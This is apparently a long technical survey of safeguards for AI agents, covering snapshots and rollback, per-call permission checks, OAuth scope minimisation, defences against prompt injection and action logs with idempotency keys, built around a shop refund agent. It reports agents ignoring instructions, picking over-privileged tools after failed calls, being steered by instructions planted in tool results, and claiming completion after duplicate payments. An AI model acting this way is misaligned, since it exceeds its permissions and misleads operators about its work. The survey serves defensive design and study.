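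Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built BranchFS, a file system in which an agent works in a branch, a separate view of a folder, and the harness later merges the branch into the original or discards it. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. With 1 MB of changes, merging took 2.1 milliseconds and discarding 0.9. BranchFS read a large file at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 without it, although a mode that reads unchanged files directly reached 7,236.

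BranchFS copies a whole file when a program first changes it, so a one-line change to a 1 GB database file copies the full gigabyte. DeltaBox works in 4 KB blocks and would copy only the blocks that changed.

A branch also lets the harness check more than an exit code before keeping a change. For example, it can upgrade a package inside the branch, run the project's tests and merge only if they pass. Wang and Zheng's process sandbox, Sandlock, can similarly show all captured file changes before anyone accepts them.

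Symbolic links are a weak point in BranchFS. If a link points to an absolute path outside the branch, BranchFS follows it to the real files. The clean-up script that deleted 48,218 live files in September reached them through junctions, the Windows counterpart of such links. A branch that followed junctions in the same way would probably not have protected those files.

### What a snapshot has to contain

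Claude Code saves file versions before each user prompt, and the user can return to one with the `/rewind` command. But it tracks only edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, and Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* warns that it misses changes made through shell commands such as `sed -i`. Agents normally install packages through the shell, so checkpointing would not have repaired the failed installation. Checkpointing also skips linked files and usually leaves out edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

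A complete copy of the files may not be enough for a rollback, as with the shop's database file and the program running on it. If the harness restores an old source file while a Python session still holds the new version in memory, the agent's next test may pass on code that no longer exists on disk. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving terminal sessions, also lists background jobs, shell settings and activated environments as state that a restore may need.

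*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two unsatisfactory extremes: restoring only the conversation, which misses changes in the operating system, and saving the full state after every turn, which adds too much overhead.

DeltaBox saves only the changes to files and processes. It keeps files in a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. It saves the files by freezing the top layer and adding an empty one above it, and restores them by switching back to the earlier stack and putting a new writable layer on top.

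To snapshot a running process, DeltaBox duplicates it with `fork`, an operating-system function. The duplicate shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen and starts a new process from it to restore the snapshot. It also writes a second copy to disk in the background, in case the system has to remove the frozen process to free memory.

DeltaBox saves files and processes together when the agent has finished a command and is waiting for the model. During a restore, the new process receives no commands until the matching files are in place.

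The researchers replayed code-repair runs in which a search program tried many paths and often returned to an earlier point. They compared DeltaBox with two self-hosted, commercial-style sandboxes, CubeSandbox and E2B, and with three combinations of standard tools, including CRIU, which saves running Linux processes to disk.

| Method | How it restores processes | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
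|---|---|---|---|
| Folder copy and replay | Repeats the earlier commands | 313 ms (one copy per run) | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | Reloads the virtual machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | Reloads the process from disk | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Reloads the virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Reloads the virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
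| DeltaBox | Duplicates the frozen process | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

If the frozen process is gone, DeltaBox restores from disk in 9.29 milliseconds.

An agent that uses snapshots only to recover from mistakes saves often and restores rarely. Over 100 tool calls, saving after each one would take about 107 seconds with E2B and about 1 second with DeltaBox, which also saves while the agent waits for the model. A single restore takes under half a second with E2B, so DeltaBox's faster restores matter mainly to programs that restore constantly. In the search runs, saving and restoring lengthened the total time by 64–86% with E2B and by 1–2% with DeltaBox.

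DeltaBox trades memory and coverage for this speed. Without limits on the number of frozen processes, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. DeltaBox also restores only the project repository it manages, so the agent's changes to files elsewhere in the virtual machine remain after a rollback.

Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, limits the slowdown from snapshots by combining two existing tools, CRIU and the copy-on-write file system ZFS. Saving state after every tool call added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 build and configuration tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for full snapshots. With a slowdown this small, speed is no longer a good reason to work without snapshots.

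### Letting the agent go back

In Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, the agent itself decides when to return to an earlier point. The system restores the files and the conversation from that point, then adds a note in which the agent has summarised the failed attempt. The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of checks. After every submission, the agent learned which check it had failed first. They also removed one part of the system at a time:

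| What GPT-5.4 could do | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Go back, with files, conversation and note | 87.8% |
| Go back without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Only continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Go back without the note | 51.2% |
| Go back without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent that rolled back its conversation but not its files did worse than one that could not roll back either. Its context described files that no longer matched those on disk. Without a note about the failed attempt, it also risked repeating the same unsuccessful decisions.

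These agents had an unusual advantage because they received feedback from the benchmark when something was wrong. The system relies on such outside checks to detect stalled runs.

### Mistakes that report success

A command can return an exit code of zero even if the agent ran the wrong program, or ran the right one on the wrong data. When the refund agent closes account 4871, the database reports success, so Yan's algorithm would keep the closure and delete the copy that could have reversed it.

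Zhuang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of test files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which caused the program to overwrite all six with valid images. Because the program worked as configured, a rollback triggered by errors would probably not have restored the files.

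An agent without rollback later made new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals, and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, failed a check and returned to the point just before the catalogue step. It kept its finished repairs, used the correct setting and passed every check.

Snapshots have to remain available after the command they were taken for has finished. Copy-on-write limits the storage this takes. Claude Code keeps file versions for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, by default for about 30 days. Someone still has to notice the mistake and choose the right snapshot to restore, and a problem was flagged in only 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

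A late restore can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with small text files that another writer changed after the agent had edited them. Restoring the whole snapshot brought back the original text and erased the other writer's changes. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, preserved changes in separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so comparing it with the snapshot would not have revealed the lost row.

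### When a restored agent pays twice

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, the person or program undoing the change must already have the power to write the old state back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the new state. A sandbox snapshot does not meet these conditions for a change in someone else's system.

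Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the operator restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections remain, so the local files no longer match the database.

With payments, this mismatch can cause new harm. Suppose the shop's agent has the right customer this time and keeps a local list of refunds:

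1. The harness takes a snapshot. The list shows that customer 4817 is still waiting for $120.
2. The agent sends the refund, and the payment service carries it out.
3. The agent marks the customer as refunded.
4. A later command fails, and the harness restores the snapshot.
5. The list again shows that customer 4817 is waiting, so the agent sends another $120.

The rollback worked as designed, but the shop has paid $240. An idempotency key prevents the second payment only if the restored agent sends the same key again. *Always-On Agents* warns that after recovery, a system that cannot tell which effects were irreversible may repeat a payment or grant a revoked permission again. Security research such as *ACRFence* (2026) treats this mismatch between restored local state and lasting external effects as a vulnerability. It recommends recording irreversible calls and checking new calls against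 that record after a restore.

The record of the agent's actions must be stored outside the state being rolled back. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), Crab gives a restored agent the saved responses to actions it has already completed, so it does not repeat them. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), if a crash interrupts a call after the system has sent the request but before it learns the outcome, the system marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request automatically. Restoring an old state also does not restore permissions revoked since then.

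The agent's own memory is a less dependable safeguard. Planarian keeps the conversation after a rollback, so the agent can still read that it sent the refund, even though the local list contradicts this. AgentRewind removes the abandoned steps and keeps only the agent's note about them. If the note omits the refund, the agent cannot learn from the restored context or files that the customer already has the money.

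## Limiting what each tool may do

A permission is a rule that allows a tool call only if the arguments, the resource, the time and the number of earlier uses all meet set conditions. A sandbox limits which hosts a program can reach, while a permission check controls what the agent can have a particular service do. The check can refuse a refund before any money leaves the shop, whereas rolling back the shop's files afterward cannot recover the money.

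### A rule for one refund

For the customer who returned her item, the shop could use this rule:

```
allow refund when
    order    == ticket.order
    customer == order.customer          # 4817
    amount   <= order.paid              # $120
    time     <  ticket.opened + 24 hours
    uses     <  1
```

The checker, the program that enforces the rule, reads the ticket and the order from the shop's own records. If it took the customer number from the model's plan, the rule would contain the same swapped digits as the call. The checker refuses every call that no rule allows.

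| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $120 to 4871 | Blocked | The order belongs to 4817 |
| $1,200 to 4817 | Blocked | The customer paid $120 |
| $120 to 4817 for another of her orders | Blocked | The ticket names a different order |
| $120 to 4817 two days later | Blocked | The permission has expired |
| A second $120 to 4817 | Blocked | The agent has used its one refund |
| $120 to 4817, who kept the item | Allowed | No condition covers the return |
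| $12 to 4817, a misplaced decimal point | Allowed | The amount is below the limit |

The limit on uses would also stop the agent that paid twice after a rollback, provided the checker stores its count outside the restored snapshot. But after the $12 refund, the same limit prevents the agent from sending the remaining $108, because it has used its only permission. A member of staff has to send the rest.

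Closing the account and sending the email each need their own rules. None of these rules would help if the order record listed the wrong customer.

### Instructions to the model and checks outside it

Putting the same limits in the agent's instructions instead would probably not have stopped the refund agent, because it thought 4871 was the right customer. A model can also disregard an instruction, as the PocketOS agent did.

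Models often use broader permissions than they need when nothing stops them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could do the job, but three had narrow permissions and three had broader ones, such as administrator access or the power to skip an approval step. Calls to the narrow tools failed with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

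The study's main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate, OPUR@k. It is the share of tasks in which the agent uses a broad tool within k turns while a sufficient narrow tool is still untried. Here k was 5. The totals below are calculated from the published rates for each type of risk:

| Model | Tasks with an over-privileged choice | OPUR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 353 | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 304 | 55.9% |
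| MiniMax-M2.7 | 236 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 202 | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 181 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 173 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 14 | 2.6% |

Failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a broad tool. It chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Even if all the remaining runs reached each of these stages, the rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4% and then 6.7%. Trying a more powerful tool after two connection errors is understandable, but it means that an agent is most likely to use its broadest tools when a run is already going badly.

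Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating reduced the rate of over-privileged tool choices in three small Qwen models, but they worked less well after failed calls. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. In one model, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. That is still far too high for a company to rely on the model's judgement alone.

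Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested how well models control the use of their permissions under attack. They connected agents with no outside defences to ten real tool servers, which had 122 sensitive tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data. Attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent chose its steps one at a time, and in 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. Each figure is an average over GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3, with 500 cases per model. Planning first lowered the success rate of attacks on every model except DeepSeek-v3.

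The researchers designed these attacks to succeed, so the percentages are poor evidence of how often agents misuse tools by accident. They do suggest that a model's own caution offers little protection once something has misled the model.

Many developers have no outside check on their agents' tool calls unless they add one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, all software kits for building agents. By default, these kits control which tools an agent has, but giving an agent a refund tool does not check whether a particular refund is authorised. Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a fixed check that refuses unauthorised calls before they run.

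Such a check works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. If the refund agent could also run shell commands and read the payment service's key, it could send the refund without going through the checker.

### Choosing among a provider's permissions

Agents often reach outside services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The provider divides this access into scopes, each covering a fixed list of operations. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope can permit transfers but cannot specify that the agent may send only $100 to Bob. A scope that permits refunds would therefore let the agent refund customer 4871 as well as customer 4817.

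An agent can still ask for fewer scopes. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, present a system that works out the smallest set for a task:

1. MiniScope reads the provider's documentation and places one scope below another if the second allows everything the first does.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
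4. The user decides whether to grant any scopes the agent lacks.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes. It holds the real credentials and adds them only to calls that pass.

The solver sets xᵥ to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 otherwise. It then minimises the total cost

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

under the condition that the selected scopes cover every planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

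Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a worse result than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan needs to read an order and issue a refund. One scope allows 4 operations, including reading orders. Another allows 5, including refunds, and a third allows 6, including both. Picking separately would select the first two scopes, whose counts add up to 9, while the solver selects the third, which allows only 6.

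Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1–6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set in 70–83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20–34%. For tasks that involved several applications, using GPT-5 to choose the scopes raised the total time from about 5 seconds to 20.

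The solver also found broad permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. These scopes let the agent change and delete emails, although the product only offered reading. Zhu and colleagues found six such connectors in ChatGPT and Claude.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. For 29.8–33.3% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2% of those built from Google's, at least two minimal sets would work, and neither contained the other.

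One such task is reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The alternative, `cloud-platform.read-only`, allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something. MiniScope's cost formula would select `bigquery` because it allows fewer operations in total, but an operator worried about accidental changes might prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`.

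Providers' risk ratings do not always help with this choice. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions that are each enough for the same task, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other reaches 11. When Xu offered six frontier models a mix of minimal and larger sets of permissions, they chose a minimal set 99.0% of the time but chose the set that allowed the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. If a provider offers only broad keys, as with the PocketOS token, none of them is narrow enough.

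### Rules about arguments

To stop a refund to the wrong customer, the checker has to look at the tool call's arguments. Engineers can write rules for these arguments by hand, which suits an agent that always does the same job. The shop could write its refund rule once and fill in the details from each ticket. A general assistant gets a different task every time, so its rules have to come from the task.

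*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for an agent's tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and lists conditions on the arguments. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, by default it tells the agent why and suggests trying another tool or other arguments.

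The first set of rules comes from the user's request alone. Later the agent may learn something that requires a change, such as the customer number. A model then proposes new rules, which is risky because the text it has just read may be wrong or malicious. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas. If P is the current set of rules, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) the set of all calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

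A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow any call that the old rules blocked. Lowering the refund limit from $120 to $60 meets this condition. Replacing customer 4817 with customer 4871 needs approval because the old rules blocked a refund to 4871.

The solver compares the rules only with each other, not with the facts. Suppose the first rules allow a refund to any customer because nobody has looked up the order yet. After the lookup, the rule-writing model restricts refunds to one customer. If it swaps digits in the customer's number and writes 4871, the solver accepts the change, because allowing only 4871 is narrower than allowing everyone. Progent still offers some protection, because the money reaches 4871 only if the agent makes the same mistake. If only the rule-writing model makes it, Progent blocks the correct refund.

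Shi and colleagues tested Progent on tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the results of tool calls. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o and approved every expansion of the rules automatically, which is the least cautious setting. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. Progent also needs extra model calls to write and update the rules, which add time and cost.

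Hand-written rules stopped every attack in the ASB benchmark. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which critiques Progent, notes that such rules are hard to write correctly. It also warns that malicious text could lead Progent to loosen its rules. The critique seems to describe an earlier version of Progent, and the solver now catches any such change. However, an operator who automatically approves every expansion of permissions gives up that protection.

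### Tying a value to its source

Sharma and colleagues prevent copying errors more directly with a system called PAuth. In PAuth, a service works out for itself which call a task requires. Applied to the refund, it would work like this:

1. The shop sends the task, "refund this order to the customer who placed it", to the order system and the payment service. The task has to come from the shop, since a customer could ask for any amount.
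2. A language model at the payment service translates the task into a short program. From this the service derives the call it should expect: `refund(order.customer, order.paid)`.
3. The agent looks up the order. The order system returns the record with a digital signature, which the agent cannot forge.
4. The agent requests a refund and passes on the signed record.
5. The payment service compares the request with the record. The record lists 4817, so a request for 4871 does not match, and the service asks the shop before going further.

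In a test with 100 tasks, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount or recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. Many of these calls resemble honest mistakes, so the result is more relevant to accidental errors than those of most attack tests.

PAuth authorised all 100 tasks without further questions when the researchers had spelled out every detail, and 71 with the original wording. The other 29 left something open, such as which channels a new colleague should join, so PAuth had to prompt the user. Translating a task cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents, and every service involved has to pay for its own translation.

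The tasks suited PAuth well, since most were clear and self-contained. The method also assumes that the model translates the task correctly. A mistranslation will usually cause PAuth to block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match a wrong call by chance. Adoption may be the larger obstacle, because either each service has to change its software or a company has to run a trusted intermediary that checks calls for the service.

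### Rules from data flow

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system that bases permissions on where information comes from. PFI splits the agent into a trusted agent, which can use every tool but reads only trusted text, and an untrusted agent, which reads everything else and has few permissions or none.

Suppose a customer writes to ask for the refund on a different bank account:

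1. PFI stores the message and shows the trusted agent only a label, such as `#DATA0`.
2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to find the account number in `#DATA0`.
3. PFI stores the answer too and returns a second label, `#DATA1`.
4. The trusted agent calls the refund tool with `#DATA1` as the account.
5. PFI detects that an untrusted value is about to enter a sensitive call. It shows the operator the value and its source, and continues only with approval.

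PFI also alerts the operator when the trusted agent is about to follow instructions found in untrusted text, such as an installation guide from the web.

PFI would not have caught the swapped digits, because it guards against bad information from outside. The shop would classify its own order database as trusted, so the trusted agent would read the correct number, 4817, directly and could still write 4871.

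PFI reduced the share of tasks with a successful attack to zero for all four models tested. For GPT-4o, the share had been 81% on a modified version of AgentDojo and 100% on a set of operating-system tasks. An attack counted as stopped whenever PFI raised an alert, so in practice the protection depends on whether people read the alerts and refuse.

The protection was expensive:

| | AgentDojo tasks | Operating-system tasks |
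|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without PFI | 81.4% | 89.5% |
| Tasks completed with PFI | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| Time per task without PFI | 5.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Time per task with PFI | 8.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Increase in model cost | 88% | 277% |

Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that agents completed without PFI but failed with it. In 76% of them, the trusted agent had mishandled the labels or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may handle the labels better. Pointless retries accounted for part of the extra time. When the untrusted agent could not answer, the trusted agent could not see why, and on the operating-system tasks it kept trying more commands.

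### Keeping the rules up to date

Someone has to decide which data PFI should trust and which tools are sensitive, and the researchers did this by hand for their tests. A company would have to revisit those decisions whenever it added a tool or data source. To avoid this work, companies often give an agent every credential its role might need when they first set it up. Noyan criticises this practice in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* because it gives the agent too much access during every task, and proposes a fixed upper limit on permissions for each role and a narrower set for each task.

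Even good rules can become outdated during a run. Suppose the shop's agent may create a replacement order, and the customer then wants a refund for the replacement. The rule names only the original order, so the checker blocks a legitimate refund. A rule covering all of the customer's orders would permit the refund without anyone having considered whether an agent should refund an order it created itself. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) has the system decide separately what an agent may do with a new resource, after an authorised call returns it and before the agent can use it.

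Less detailed rules need less upkeep. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents Conleash, a system that asks users to approve a bounded range of actions instead of a whole tool. Conleash made the right decision on 98.2% of steps in the paper's own benchmark, and 15 of 16 users preferred it to approving whole tools or leaving consent to a language model.

### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

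The refund rule limits each refund to the payment listed in the order record. Suppose the shop also runs a stock agent that can correct order records. If the stock agent enters the payment as $1,200 instead of $120, the refund agent can pay out $1,200. Both agents stay within their permissions, and a reviewer who checked each permission separately would probably approve both.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents start work. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. First, the first agent can write something that the second reads, or the two can exchange messages. Second, their permissions reach far enough across the organisation. Parisel measures this reach with a distance between two actions:

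d = F · 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit of the organisation that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0 and a department has depth 1. F is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in different departments are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, and two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart.

The stock agent writes the sales department's order records. The refund agent reads those records and the finance department's payment records, so the largest distance between what the first agent writes and what the second reads is at least 0.5. If the company sets its threshold at 0.3, the method draws an arrow from the stock agent to the refund agent. It then counts anything the refund agent can do as something the stock agent can cause.

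The same analysis covers agents that approve other agents' requests. Such an agent may decide who gets access to payments even if it has no access itself.

Parisel illustrates the method with an example but does not test it on real companies. The method's results depend heavily on the organisation chart. If the shop kept orders and payments in one department, the distance would be at most 0.25 and the arrow would disappear, although the stock agent could cause the same loss. Drawing every possible arrow would avoid this, but in a large company it might produce too many warnings for anyone to review.

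The third part of Noyan's proposal is to forbid a dangerous combination once someone has found it. A ban would be awkward here because the shop needs both agents. The shop could instead take the refund limit from the payment service's record of the original charge, which the stock agent cannot edit.

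## Logging every action so that a run can be reconstructed and resumed

A checker can enforce a limit of one refund per ticket only if it has a record of whether the agent has already sent one. A harness that restarts after a crash needs the same information. An action log can provide it, as long as the agent cannot alter the log. After a mistake, the log also helps people work out how it happened and what else it affected.

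### What each record contains

In the original example, where the agent swapped two digits of the customer number, the log entry for the refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Return the payment for the customer's order | Compare the call with the task |
| Arguments | Customer 4871, $120 | Check or repeat the exact request |
| Source of each input | Amount from record 1 (order lookup), customer from record 2 (agent's plan) | Trace a wrong value |
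| Authority | The agent's refund permission and the customer's ticket | Find out what allowed the call |
| Time | Sent at 10:00:00, answered at 10:00:01 | Order events and check deadlines |
| Outcome | Refund succeeded | Decide whether anything needs repair |
| Undo handle | The payment service's number for this refund | Find the effect and offset it |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar list and adds any human approval, the versions of the agent's code and tools, and the agent that delegated the work. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because the form varies between models, the text may contain private information, and providers may forbid storing it. The format has no separate field for undoing an action.

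Such a field often has to stay empty, because few agent systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works, which deal far more with storing and retrieving information than with recovering from errors. The collection is selective, so it can't show exactly how rare rollback is.

### Intent first, outcome afterwards

The order in which the harness writes these fields matters if it crashes. With a write-ahead log, a refund goes like this:

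1. The harness writes the intent, arguments and authority to the log and waits until the disk has stored them.
2. It sends the request to the payment service.
3. It adds the outcome when the reply arrives.

Because the harness logs the intent before making the call, a crash between steps 2 and 3 leaves an intent without an outcome. On restart, the harness can reuse the saved results of finished calls and investigate only the call with no recorded outcome. If it wrote the whole record after the reply, the same crash could leave a completed refund with no record, and if it wrote the outcome in advance, the log might list a refund that never happened.

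*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that stores the agent's proposed action and the decision to allow it before the action runs. The system computes the state of a run only from the log, so it can resume without having the model make the same decisions again. When Janus sits between the agent and a tool server, it holds each call until the record is safely stored. Developers can instead use Janus as a library, but then the agent's own program makes the call and could ignore a refusal.

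Arslan killed the coordinating program 225 times at different points in simulated runs, and each resumed run ended the same way as an uninterrupted one. Another test killed and restarted the log writer 81,033 times without corrupting the log. But when Arslan killed the main process and switched to its copy, one of 40 confirmed records was missing. If that record had been the one showing the intent to refund, the restarted system would have had no reason to check whether the money had gone out.

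*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), by contrast, is designed so that logging never delays or stops the agent, which means it may drop records when its storage is full. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and every expected call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. But it captured only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for.

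NovaFabric can also replay a run using the model's saved answers. Only two of ten runs that used tools completed this way, because the replay did not supply the saved tool results. A log with these gaps may be enough to study a failure, but a harness can't safely use it to resume payments.

### When a refund times out

Suppose the agent has the right customer this time. The harness logs the intent to refund $120 to customer 4817 and sends the request, but no reply comes. The request may have got lost, the refund may have gone through and only the reply got lost, or the service may still be working on it. In the last case, even a careful agent can pay twice:

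| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests the refund |
| 10:00:30 | The request times out |
| 10:00:35 | The agent looks up the customer's refunds and finds none |
| 10:00:40 | The agent sends the request again, and it succeeds |
| 10:01:30 | The service finishes the first request and pays another $120 |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services with such faults. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models nearly always checked after a timeout, but this helped only when the check could show what had happened:

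| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still working on it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and reported success | 74% |

These percentages describe how agents respond to faults, not how often faults occur. Across all models combined, the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. An operator who reads only the final report would usually miss the second payment.

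Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem by itself. Suppose a request is either lost or carried out by the service an hour later. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then an empty list of refunds. If the request was lost, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task. Since the evidence is identical, it will also resend a request that was only delayed. If it does so before the hour is up, the customer receives two refunds.

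Waiting before checking works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When the delay in Li's simulation varied between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking completed 84% of tasks exactly once and averaged 50 simulated minutes per task. When every action had an idempotency key, with middleware adding any that were missing, agents completed 94% exactly once and averaged 1.5 minutes.

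Giving agents a way to check whether an action has already happened can lead to more duplicates. Among the strongest models, agents duplicated 28–31% of actions that they could look up but not safely repeat, compared with 13% of actions that they could not look up. In the latter case, they usually asked a person.

### Idempotency keys and rewritten requests

If both requests had carried the same idempotency key, the service would have paid only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the first version of its API saves the response to the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with that key. Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different parameters. It may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key starts a new request. An agent that crashes on Friday and retries on Monday could therefore pay twice even with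 the same key, so the harness should check the time of the original intent before retrying.

When Li added optional keys to every action that was unsafe to repeat, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the slow-request tests, no retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

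A harness can compute the key itself, but some formulas can give a retry a different key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives the key from the agent, the type of action, the full content of the request and the current time period. The key therefore changes if the model rewords the refund's note from "Item returned" to "Returned item", or if the retry falls into the next time period.

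*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) builds the key from selected fields only, so rewording a note need not change it. But if those fields were the order and the amount, the service would treat refunds for two identical items in the same order as a single refund. The safest method is to create a random key, store it with the intent, and resend the recorded request word for word rather than have the model rewrite it.

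Every program between the agent and the service has to pass the key on. Janus stores a key with each held action, but its connection to tool servers does not forward the key, so a server that crashes at the wrong moment may receive the same call twice. Automatic retries in the connecting software are also dangerous when a service does not accept keys. In Li's tests, they lowered the share of runs completed exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software resent the request before reporting the timeout to the model.

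### Choosing a safe next step

If the key has expired or the service never accepted one, the harness has to work from whatever evidence it can get. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, keep a list of everything that could have happened and remove the possibilities that new evidence rules out. They block any action that could cause harm under one of the remaining possibilities, however unlikely it is. For the refund, assuming the payment service's list is up to date, this gives:

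| Evidence | Remaining possibilities | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, and the key is still valid | Lost, completed or in progress | Retry with the same key |
| Timeout, and there is no valid key | Lost, completed or in progress | Look up the refund |
| The list shows no refund | Lost or in progress | Wait |
| Still no refund after the service's guaranteed time limit | Lost | Send the request again |
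| The list shows the refund | Completed | Record the outcome and continue |
| No key, lookup or time limit | Lost, completed or in progress | Hand the case to a person |

The researchers compared several ways of choosing among the permitted steps in 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead, a method that looked only one step ahead and two sets of fixed rules each safely completed 28. The planner incurred slightly lower simulated fees than the fixed rules, but took about 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with about 0.14 seconds for each set of rules.

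Advice from the planner did help two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. They safely completed 30 of 58 cases with the advice and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. Their false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76. The same safety check blocked harmful actions in both conditions, so the advice mainly helped the models find useful permitted steps. Advice from the fixed rules might have worked just as well, but nobody tested it.

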